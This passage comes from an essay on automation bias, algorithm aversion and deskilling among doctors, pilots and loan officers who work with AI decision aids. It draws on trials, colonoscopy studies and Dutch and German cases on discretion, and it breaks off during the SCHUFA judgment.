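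Doctors who have been trained to evaluate AI output critically still follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. About 70 per cent chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the other group, and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, against 90.5 per cent. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether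 it reduced the problem.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a system made on its own, whereas researchers chose the errors in the experiments above. They built CORA, which searches medical literature and answers with citations, and ran it on Llama-4 Scout, an open model that newer models now outperform. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer.

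The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of these the physician gave up the right answer. Those 17 are 35 per cent of the cases in which wrong advice could have displaced a right answer, but only 2.3 per cent of all decisions.

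The choice of denominator can therefore make the same behaviour look alarming or trivial. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, reports a low rate of automation bias, about 7 per cent. It divides the 38 correct judgements that experts abandoned after wrong advice by all 560 assessments, including the many in which the advice was right or the expert had no reason to change. Correct advice led experts to fix only 29 wrong judgements, so their changes of mind did more harm than good.

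### What makes people more likely to follow

Expertise usually protects people, though not always completely. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as beginners when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a sharper contrast when an AI marked aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both with and without the AI. The study had only nine readers, so a few individuals could account for the difference. The pilots with the false fire alarm also showed that experience does not protect everyone.

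Expertise helps partly because experts can check advice more easily. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently. A specialist can look at the marked spot on the scan and recognize a normal branch of the artery, while a novice may have to trust the mark.

The evidence on workload is unclear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts abandoned a correct judgement, but when they did, their estimates seemed to be further off under time pressure. These are descriptive figures from a few dozen cases. People with too little time to review anything, like the software reviewers whose queue doubled, are in a different position.

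A good record also encourages people to rely on an aid, as it should, but they can keep trusting it after the conditions that justified their trust have changed. In the cockpit experiment, students who believed that the aid made them more accurate committed more errors of both kinds. So did those who felt that it let them "off-load responsibility", and this belief had the strongest correlation with following wrong directions (0.66). But Skitka asked about these beliefs after the flights, so some students may have been explaining their own behaviour.

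Feeling responsible seems to have the opposite effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that those who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often against other cues and made fewer errors. But when the researchers imposed accountability on some pilots, it made no significant difference. An employer who requires staff to sign for their decisions may therefore not get them to check more.

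Convincing presentation makes wrong advice harder to resist. When Chanda and colleagues divided the decisions by whether the physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they found this pattern:

| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's answer when it was right and the physician wrong | Gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
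| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Physicians who saw no support rarely followed wrong advice, but they also rejected most of the right advice. Those who saw support switched almost as readily to wrong answers as to right ones. The numbers in the last column are small, and the citations were not randomly assigned. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have read the citation generously, in which case the citation did not cause the switch.

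A system's own explanations can have a similar effect. *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems* (Fischer, 2024) cites an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Designers usually add explanations and citations so that users can check the advice, but checking takes effort, and a citation can reassure someone who never reads the source.

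### Refusing advice that is right

People also err in the opposite direction. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiological societies, describes "algorithmic aversion", the rejection of a system's information, as the opposite of automation bias. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey gave the effect its usual name, algorithm aversion, in 2015. They had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with money at stake. Participants who had seen the model forecast, and therefore err, were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

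People are not averse to algorithms in general. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that ordinary people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Experienced professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. The preference for algorithmic advice is consistent with the evidence of aversion if people start with a good opinion of algorithms but forgive their mistakes less readily than human ones, although differences between the tasks may also explain the contrast.

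Refusing right advice can lead to more errors than following wrong advice. In the dermatology study, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right in 171 decisions. Physicians still did not reach the right answer in 61 of these, whereas wrong advice led them to give up a right answer in 17 decisions. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. According to Sánchez, those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The physicians may have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial in which AI did improve physicians' diagnoses, but physicians and AI together again showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

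People sometimes override a system when its advice is wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers see a computed risk score for each report of abuse or neglect and decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. Nobody had told the workers which ones, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong than when it was right, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

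These were real decisions made by people who did the job every day, so the finding deserves at least as much weight as one from an experiment with students. Unlike the radiology beginners, the workers also had their own information about the family, from the caller and from public records. They did not catch every faulty score, and a record of overrides can't show whether each investigation was justified. But it does show that people can work with a score for a long time and still judge cases for themselves.

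### A thousand decisions

Suppose a system advises on 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and is right in 900. Overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision, while overriding a right one always gives the wrong decision. The number of right decisions is therefore 900, plus the number of wrong recommendations the person overrides, minus the number of right ones she overrides.

| What the person does | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
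|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every recommendation | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides 60, mostly well | 40 | 20 | 92% |
| Overrides 60, mostly badly | 20 | 40 | 88% |
| Overrides 60 at random (on average) | 6 | 54 | 85.2% |

The people with 92 and 88 per cent accuracy override the system equally often, so a manager who tracks only the override rate can't tell them apart. Both show independence, but the one with 88 per cent would have done better to accept all of the system's advice. To gain from overriding, a person has to find cases in which the system is more likely wrong than right, although it is wrong in only one case in ten overall.

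The person with 88 per cent also does better than chance. A third of the recommendations she overrides are wrong, which is more than three times the share she would find by overriding at random. She evidently sees something in the files but gives it too much weight. She would do well to send her doubtful cases to a colleague instead of deciding them alone.

The physicians in the dermatology study were in much the same position. Calculated from the published counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. The physicians corrected 31 of its 92 errors but got 67 questions wrong that it had answered correctly, which left them with 608 right answers. The system made them much more accurate than they were alone, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied all its answers.

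Accuracy counts all errors equally, which is only one possible criterion for making decisions. The 20 errors that the less accurate person corrects might be missed cancers, and the 40 she introduces might be needless recalls for a second scan. In that case, her overrides do more good than harm for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than twice as bad as a needless recall, and she may have accepted the lower accuracy on purpose.

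### When deference is reasonable

Someone who accepts every recommendation a system makes may be reasoning well. If she knows that the system is right nine times in ten, that she alone is right eight times in ten, and that she can't spot its errors, accepting is the best she can do. Her deference counts as rational if she has good grounds to believe that the system is more reliable than she is in cases like this one, and would stop relying on it if those grounds failed. Acceptance that lacks either or both of these conditions is uncritical, though on an ordinary day it produces the same record of decisions as rational deference.

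The difference between rational deference and uncritical acceptance matters for autonomy. A person who defers rationally no longer judges each case, but she still uses her own judgement to decide which cases to leave to the system. A family doctor does this when she trusts a laboratory's blood count but sends the sample back if the figure is impossible. A person who accepts advice uncritically judges neither the case itself nor whether to leave it to the system.

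Decision-makers can struggle to find good grounds for trusting a system's advice. Sánchez recounts that hundreds of American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers did, they found that it missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not have worked out these rates from experience. A doctor who trusted the program because her hospital had bought it had a reason, but that reason depended on a check that nobody had made. With an accurate error rate for local patients, she could have decided for reasons of her own whether to follow the alerts.

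People also follow bad advice from other people. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either a human expert or AI, and it harmed their accuracy about as much under either label. A hospital that replaces a respected but fallible consultant with a program may therefore not make its junior doctors any more deferential.

This reasoning applies only to questions of fact. We can say a program is right 90 per cent of the time only if we can compare its answers with the right ones, and no such record exists for how much a month in bed matters to a patient. A doctor can therefore rationally defer to a program about survival but have no grounds to defer to it about how much that month matters.

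### Signs that someone judged the advice

Agreement with good advice is little evidence that a person judged it, and a single override may be a whim. Comparing how the person responds to right and wrong advice gives better evidence. The physicians who disagreed with CORA switched to its answer in 64 per cent of cases when it was right, and gave up their own right answer in 35 per cent of cases when it was wrong. If they had switched out of habit, the two rates would have been equal. The 29-point gap suggests that they were exercising some judgment, but it narrowed to 12 points when a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, so they were partly judging whether the answer had support.

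Another sign is what people looked at before they decided. Eye movements showed that the breast-screening readers had barely inspected some of the cancers, which their decisions alone could not have shown. For a loan officer, the equivalent might be whether she opened the file before she approved the loan. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw recommends that researchers give people a real chatbot they are free to ignore, and observe whether they open it, what they ask, and whether they follow its answers. However, someone can open a file without reading it, and an expert may need only a glance.

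People's own accounts are weaker evidence. The pilots who shut down an engine sincerely believed that the message alone was not enough reason to do so, and Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An explanation written after the decision may describe what a careful person would have noticed rather than what the writer did notice. It is stronger evidence if it includes a detail that the recommendation didn't supply and that somebody can verify, such as the applicant's stay in hospital.

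The most direct test is to change either the recommendation or the file and keep the other constant. An examiner can give comparable officers the same loan file with opposite recommendations. If their decisions follow the recommendation whatever the file contains, they are accepting the advice. The examiner can also keep the recommendation and alter the file, for example by adding a fraud conviction, to see whether anyone reacts. Planted errors belong in training exercises, because in live work they would harm real applicants or patients, but officers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual.

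Rational deference needs a different test, because a person who defers for good reasons may still miss an error she had no means of detecting. She can state in advance when she would not rely on the system, for example with self-employed applicants whose income the score handles badly. Her record will then show whether she treats those cases differently. If she can't name any such cases, or names some but approves them as quickly as the rest, her trust is probably uncritical.

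Researchers cannot plant an error in advice about values, because there is no agreed right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* suggests looking instead at whether people share the adviser's reasons as well as its verdict. Its 121 participants often preferred an adviser that shared their values but not their verdict, so agreeing with a verdict is distinct from agreeing with the reasons for it. The experiment did not test whether people follow bad advice, but it did find that they were more reluctant to delegate than to consult. Participants rejected every adviser in 12 per cent of choices when the task was only to consult one, and in 38 per cent when the adviser would act on their behalf. A judge who accepts a bail recommendation has assessed the values in it only if she can say which of its reasons she shares and what tolerance for risk would have led her to decide the other way.

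## Losing the skill to judge without the system

Someone who defers to a system for good reasons needs some skill in the task itself to notice when those reasons fail. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how automation can wear that skill away in industrial plants where a computer keeps a process steady while an operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong. She observed that designers who distrust the operator automate whatever they can and leave him the tasks they cannot think how to automate.

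An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent his shifts watching a screen may be a beginner again when he takes over. He can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own overcorrection. He also takes over only when something is already wrong, when running the plant requires more skill than usual.

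Bainbridge thought the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault also deteriorates with disuse. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant's current state. An operator who suddenly has to step in lacks that feel, even if his skills are intact.

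A loan officer can lose this skill in a similar way. Suppose she used to decide 50 applications a week. A new system now decides the 45 ordinary ones and passes her the five odd ones, though she may overrule it on any of the 50. After a year of studying few ordinary files, she is less sure how much a self-employed plumber's income normally varies from month to month. The odd cases become harder to judge because she has less to compare them with. She starts to distrust her own doubts, accepts more recommendations, and gets even less practice, although her formal power to overrule the system hasn't changed.

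If the officer's skill fades far enough, her overrides will cause more errors than they correct, and her employer will have good reason to tell her to stop overriding the system. Deskilling can therefore make it sensible to defer to the system, even for someone whose judgement was worth having when it arrived. She may not notice the change, because the desk's results stay good as long as the system is running.

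Bainbridge also doubted that people could supervise a system that outperforms them. If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, she argued, the person supervising it has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept, which makes supervision "an impossible task". Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

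Her paper is an argument based on studies of process control, and it does not measure how fast anyone's judgement declines. Parts of the argument apply only loosely to office decisions. Loan officers don't need fine motor control and usually have time to look things up, but they too rely on knowledge that comes from handling many cases and learning how those cases turned out.

### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

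In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked for deskilling among doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. These doctors search for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

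At the end of 2021, four clinics in Poland introduced a program that marks possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The date of each examination then determined whether the program was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Researchers compared examinations done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the program. All 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

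Before the program was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without the program, or 22.4 per cent. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

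The comparison is observational, so something other than the program may have caused the fall. The patients' median age dropped from 62 to 59, and adenomas are much more common in older people. The researchers adjusted for whether patients were at least 60, but this doesn't account for age differences within each group. Other changes, such as a higher share of men, would normally have raised the detection rate. The two clinics with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to their usual level after an unusually good period.

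The clinics also became much busier after Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed them to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose by 74 per cent, from 795 to 1,382. If the doctors hurried, they would have found fewer adenomas even if their skill had not declined. The study has no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025), a gastroenterologist at Stanford, singles out this gap because inspection time could significantly affect detection.

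Another reason for caution is that doctors using the program found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, which is also below the 28.4 per cent they had achieved unaided before its introduction. Perhaps they had lost skill and the program made up for only part of the loss, but a change in patients or a heavier workload would also have lowered detection rates both with and without the program. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if a trial compared only the later examinations, the program would appear to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, even though both rates were lower than before. They suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefit in this way, though Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial had already been working with AI.

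Even if the program did cause the fall, disuse is a poor explanation for it. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and they still performed almost half of their later examinations without the program. Budzyń and colleagues suppose instead that people who get used to support become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during a colonoscopy when they used AI. We can't tell from a low detection rate alone whether a doctor has become less attentive, and might recover as soon as she makes an effort, or has lost the skill and would need to retrain.

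### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The study classed doctors with more than 1,000 past colonoscopies as experienced. The researchers counted examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Unlike counting adenomas, this does not require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

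| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate also looks higher after they stopped using it than before they started, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The researchers had expected the improvement to last. Three of the seven doctors performed no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

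For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 per cent lower after they had used AI than before (confidence interval 24 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher). The corresponding estimate for Poland was 31 per cent lower (11 to 47 per cent lower). The Norwegian result counts against a fall as large as the Polish estimate but is consistent with a smaller one. The Norwegian study also has weaknesses, since all the doctors went through the phases in the same order and there was no comparison group that never used AI.

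The Polish doctors who were tested without the program could still have it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all. If the Polish doctors had merely become less attentive, the Norwegians might have become less attentive too, then recovered during months of unaided work. Neither study tested this explanation.

In a third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed doctors from 2021 to 2023 at a single centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who started with detection rates of 25 per cent or more improved over time when working without AI, while the others showed no significant change. Like the Polish doctors, they all kept switching between assisted and unassisted work, so switching alone doesn't seem to cause a decline. But those who improved may have done so for reasons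 unrelated to AI.

Responding to criticism in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers repeated that they had found no evidence of deskilling, but considered the available studies too different in length, population and method for definite conclusions. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that more research is needed to confirm the effect. In his review of clinical reasoning, Sánchez similarly concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not show how large or lasting the harm is.

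### Thinking with language models

The colonoscopy evidence concerns a narrow visual skill. Language models can take over much more of a person's thinking, but the evidence on how this affects their reasoning is weaker.

Some of the evidence for this loss of skill is self-reported. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. Cognitive offloading, the practice of handing mental work to something or someone else, mediated the association. But the association may also arise because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. A self-assessment also can't show whether people have lost the ability to check arguments or have just stopped doing it.

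Experiments that take the tool away provide better evidence about ability. In *Your brain on ChatGPT*, a preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), some participants wrote essays with a language model. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that these participants had weaker connectivity between brain regions, remembered less of their own essays, and continued to underperform when they later wrote unaided. The brain recordings are weak evidence of deskilling, because people who hand over part of a task can be expected to do less mental work during it. Poor recall is also unsurprising in people who did not compose all of their text. The later unaided writing is the relevant test, but it shows performance soon after assisted work, before participants had much chance to readjust.

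In Darvishi's experiment, students gave worse feedback once their AI prompts stopped. They may have lost a skill, failed to develop one while relying on the prompts, or needed time to change their routine. To show a lasting loss, researchers would have to measure people's ability before they used the tool, compare them with people who never used it, and test both groups unaided more than once over months or years.

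Research on navigation comes closer to this. Margondai and colleagues cite a study by Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) in which people who had relied more on satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory when they had to find their way unaided. The pattern also appeared in a three-year follow-up. But people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use satellite navigation in the first place, and finding a route is very different from judging a loan or a diagnosis.

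Bengio and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI can affect people's autonomy through their cognitive skills, the way they form beliefs and preferences, and the way they make and act on decisions. They find that the effects vary with the person, the setting and the kind of use. They describe research on critical thinking and offloading as "nascent" and see "major evidence gaps" on autonomy generally. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings with AI, limited access to records of real use, and few long-term studies, so they struggle to tell a temporary adjustment from a lasting change. Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative that individual losses could add up to wider harm, for example by leaving institutions unable to oversee AI. (Their summary gives the Polish fall in detection as 6 per cent, but it was 6 percentage points.)

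### Skills people never learn, and skills they can drop

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Later generations are in a worse position than operators whose skills have faded, because people relearn a forgotten skill much faster than they first learned it, as memory research has found since the nineteenth century. A loan officer who assessed files herself for ten years could probably regain much of her judgement with a few weeks of practice. A trainee who has only ever confirmed scores would have to learn to assess files from the beginning, and there might be nobody left to teach him.

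Before-and-after studies can't detect whether training with a system keeps people from developing a skill, because a skill they never had can't decline. Even the "inexperienced" doctors in Norway had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. Researchers would have to compare the unaided performance of people who trained with a system and people who trained without it.

Using a decision-support system early in training does not always hinder learning. *Reply to Henry and East* cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues (2025), which reports that computer-aided detection during initial training improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. Trainees learn what polyps look like when the program points out ones they have overlooked, whereas a trainee loan officer learns very little about applicants from a score given without reasons.

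People also give up skills for good reasons. Few store managers need to calculate the best order quantity by hand now that a formula does it better, and those who forget the method can spend the time on something else. But the chain still needs someone who can tell when the formula is failing. If all 400 managers drop the skill because they rely on head office, and head office relies on the supplier, each decision may be sensible, but the company loses the ability to evaluate its own orders.

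An organisation needs to know what a skill is for before it can sensibly let its staff lose it. A bank might decide that its loan officers no longer need to estimate the risk of default but must still be able to recognise applicants whom the credit-scoring system handles badly. It could then give them practice with those cases. If the bank installs the system without considering which skills its officers still need, they may lose both.

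### The calculator objection

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that people who rely on writing will become forgetful. People had similar fears about printing, calculators and search engines. Margondai and colleagues acknowledge that these inventions redistributed mental work without the collapse people had feared, so a sceptic may ask why AI should be different.

Margondai and colleagues give three reasons. Writing and calculators each replaced one limited function, whereas AI can replace judgement itself. Companies often design AI products to keep people using them. And a personalised system builds a model of its user while the user practises less. The first reason is the strongest, though it applies better to language models than to a program that flags polyps. The second is more relevant to consumer products than to a hospital's diagnostic software. The third, as they concede, doesn't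 apply to systems that retain nothing about their users. Even when a system does learn a doctor's habits, she loses skill only if she stops practising, which she might do just as easily with a system that stored nothing about her.

The objection is right about many component skills. The store manager from the stock example could lose the ability to work out expected costs and still decide how much a disappointed customer matters. She would also know something was wrong if the program recommended ordering 1,000 units of a product that has never sold more than 120 in a week. Her judgement would remain intact because she could recognise a bad result without repeating the calculation.

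This safeguard is missing when the person can't see the component's errors. A doctor can judge a polyp only after she or the program has found it. If she can no longer search well on her own, knowing what to do about polyps won't help her with the ones the program misses. Likewise, a manager who chooses a supplier from a language model's summary of three contracts may reason flawlessly about the summary, but she won't know that it left out a penalty clause unless she reads the contracts.

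People may also learn something they need for the overall judgement by practising a component skill. Before the store manager had the program, she had to look at the shelves and talk to customers to decide what to order, and she learned from this what an empty shelf cost the store. If she stops because the program orders for her, her view of the shortage cost will go out of date, although she still has full authority to change the figure. She can safely give up the arithmetic if she keeps talking to her customers.

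People who rely on a tool instead of their own skill also need the tool to be available, or they need to be able to wait until it is. An accountant whose calculator breaks can finish the sum tomorrow, but a doctor whose detection program fails during an examination can't easily wait, because the patient is already there.

### The hypothesis of autonomy surrender

Margondai and colleagues combine these concerns in a theory of "autonomy surrender". They distinguish the attention a person has available for active judgement in a given session from her underlying competence. She can restore her attention within minutes or hours by taking in less information and thinking for herself. Competence builds up through practice and decays over weeks to years of disuse. They propose that people hand over decisions little by little without noticing what they are losing, until they pass a threshold beyond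 which taking control back becomes much harder.

The distinction between attention and competence is useful, and it fits the uncertainty over the Polish doctors. The theory's new claim is that there is a threshold, which nobody has tested. Ordinary theories of skill decay predict that unaided performance declines roughly in proportion to how much a person has delegated. Margondai and colleagues predict that it holds up fairly well until delegation passes the threshold, then drops sharply. They say that a strictly linear decline across all levels of delegation would refute their claim.

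Testing this would be difficult. Each person may have a different threshold, and if one doctor's performance drops sharply after six months and another's after two years, the group average could still decline smoothly. Researchers would therefore have to test each person repeatedly without the system. But every unaided test is also practice, and might prevent the decline they are trying to detect. Testing less often would reduce this problem but give a less exact picture of when the drop occurred.

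The existing studies can't support or undermine the theory until it predicts roughly where the threshold lies. If doctors' skills decline, its proponents can say that the doctors have passed the threshold, and if they don't, that the doctors have yet to reach it. Margondai and colleagues call the evidence "convergent rather than conclusive", so it is surprising that they conclude that AI does some harm to "every human" who uses it.

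The last stage they describe is "preference inversion", in which a person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task adequately alone, and discounts or denies the loss. They require all three conditions to avoid treating every preference for help as a disorder. A loan officer who knows she can no longer assess applications, and is content to leave them to the system because it assesses them better, would count as delegating rationally. She may well be right to delegate, but she still can't competently use her power to overrule the system.

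## Formal authority, law and responsibility

A loan officer who has kept all her skill may still stop overruling the system because her employer has made disagreeing with it slow and risky. The bank's policy names her as the person who decides, and she can reject a recommendation on her screen. But if she does, she has to fill in a form for her manager, and she falls behind on her target of 60 files a day. If the borrower later defaults, the bank has a signed record that she approved the loan against the system's recommendation.

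### When agreement is the safe course

A rough calculation shows how much such pressures can matter. Let *p* be the chance, in the officer's own judgement, that the recommendation is wrong. Following a wrong recommendation costs her *F* in blame, overriding a right one costs her *O*, and every override costs her *t* in time and paperwork. Overriding is the better course for her only if

p × F > (1 − p) × O + t

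If she would be blamed equally for either mistake and there is no paperwork, she should override whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. Suppose instead that a mistaken override would bring her five times as much blame as following bad advice, and that filling in the form is half as bad for her as being blamed for following bad advice (*F* = 1, *O* = 5, *t* = 0.5). She would then have to be about 92 per cent sure that the recommendation is wrong before overriding it. Her authority is the same, but she has reason not to use it even when she is 90 per cent sure.

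*F* covers only mistakes that come to light. If she follows a wrong recommendation to refuse a loan, nobody learns that the applicant would have repaid. *F* is then close to zero, and she gains nothing by approving him, however certain she is that he would repay.

The figures are invented, and some officers will follow their conscience even when it harms them. But real decision-makers face similar pressures. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare advises risk their licences, and the software reviewers had twice as many requests to get through. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, also told the *Financial Times* that people who oversee algorithms have tight schedules and many cases (Ford School, 2025).

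Employers have good reasons to ask for written justifications, which can expose an officer who favours her friends or alert head office to a closed road. But the bank asks for reasons only when the officer disagrees with the system. It therefore does not find out whether she exercised any judgement when she agreed, and she learns that she will not have to defend agreeing.

Holding her accountable for the result either way would bring *F* and *O* closer together. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes an experiment in which people who had to justify their strategies and results in simulated flights made fewer errors of omission and commission. Imposed accountability made no significant difference to professional pilots, however, so it is uncertain how well this would work on a lending desk.

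### From front-line officials to system designers

Rules and software can also remove an official's discretion altogether. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how this happened in two Dutch agencies, one of which awarded student grants.

Grant officials once had great freedom to judge whether an applicant was gifted enough and poor enough, and to set the amount of the grant. They knew most of their students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They also decided that a girl needed less money than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When a head of department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

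In the mid-1960s the agency began to use computers to store records and print decisions. It had to sort decisions into standard categories to print them from templates. Those categories required a standard assessment, which required standard data. By the early 1980s, officials could do little except accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they "merely pressed a button". From 1986 a detailed new law governed the assessment, staff typed in students' forms, and the computer decided. An official looked at a case only if the student formally objected.

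In the reconstruction of Eilon's argument, the system takes over analysis first and the criterion for choosing last. The Dutch computer, by contrast, started with clerical work at the end of the process. It needed standard inputs, so the earlier steps had to be standardised too, from the last back towards the first. The computer displaced the officials' judgement even though it could not imitate it.

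Bovens and Zouridis distinguish three stages, and in the first two an official still has some part in individual cases.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the computer | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human involvement in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Official's discretion | Ample | Little | None |

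Their other case is speeding fines. A police officer who stopped a driver could let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under a system introduced in 1990, a camera records the number plate and a computer issues a fixed fine. The law no longer permits a reduction for a missing sign. The software only partly explains these changes, because legislators rewrote the rules in both cases and the number of grant applicants had also grown.

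The discretion that officials lost went partly to designers and legal staff, who have to decide what vague terms mean and which definitions to use when they turn the law into instructions for a computer. For example, an administrative court rejected the way the designers of the student finance system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses. A designer who misreads a rule harms everyone it covers, rather than only one official's clients. Bovens and Zouridis therefore ask who checks the designers and to whom they are accountable.

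The grant officials clearly lost autonomy, but many students probably gained from the change. A computer doesn't take into account whether a student arrived by car, and research at comparable agencies found that decisions became legally much sounder when expert systems fully supported them. The designers gained a somewhat different kind of autonomy from the one the officials lost, because they exercise judgement over rules and never meet individual students, such as one whose parents refuse to pay.

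The phrase "merely pressed a button" describes the officials' work without measuring how often they rejected a proposal. Bovens and Zouridis also limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under a legal framework, and they leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. If-then rules are easy to program, but a law that requires an official to weigh several interests is much harder. In a later chapter, Zouridis and Bovens (2020) extended the idea to organisations that use data science to direct their resources.

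### The SCHUFA judgment

Discretion can also move to another company. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, compares a person with others who have similar characteristics to calculate the probability that she will repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the actual decisions.

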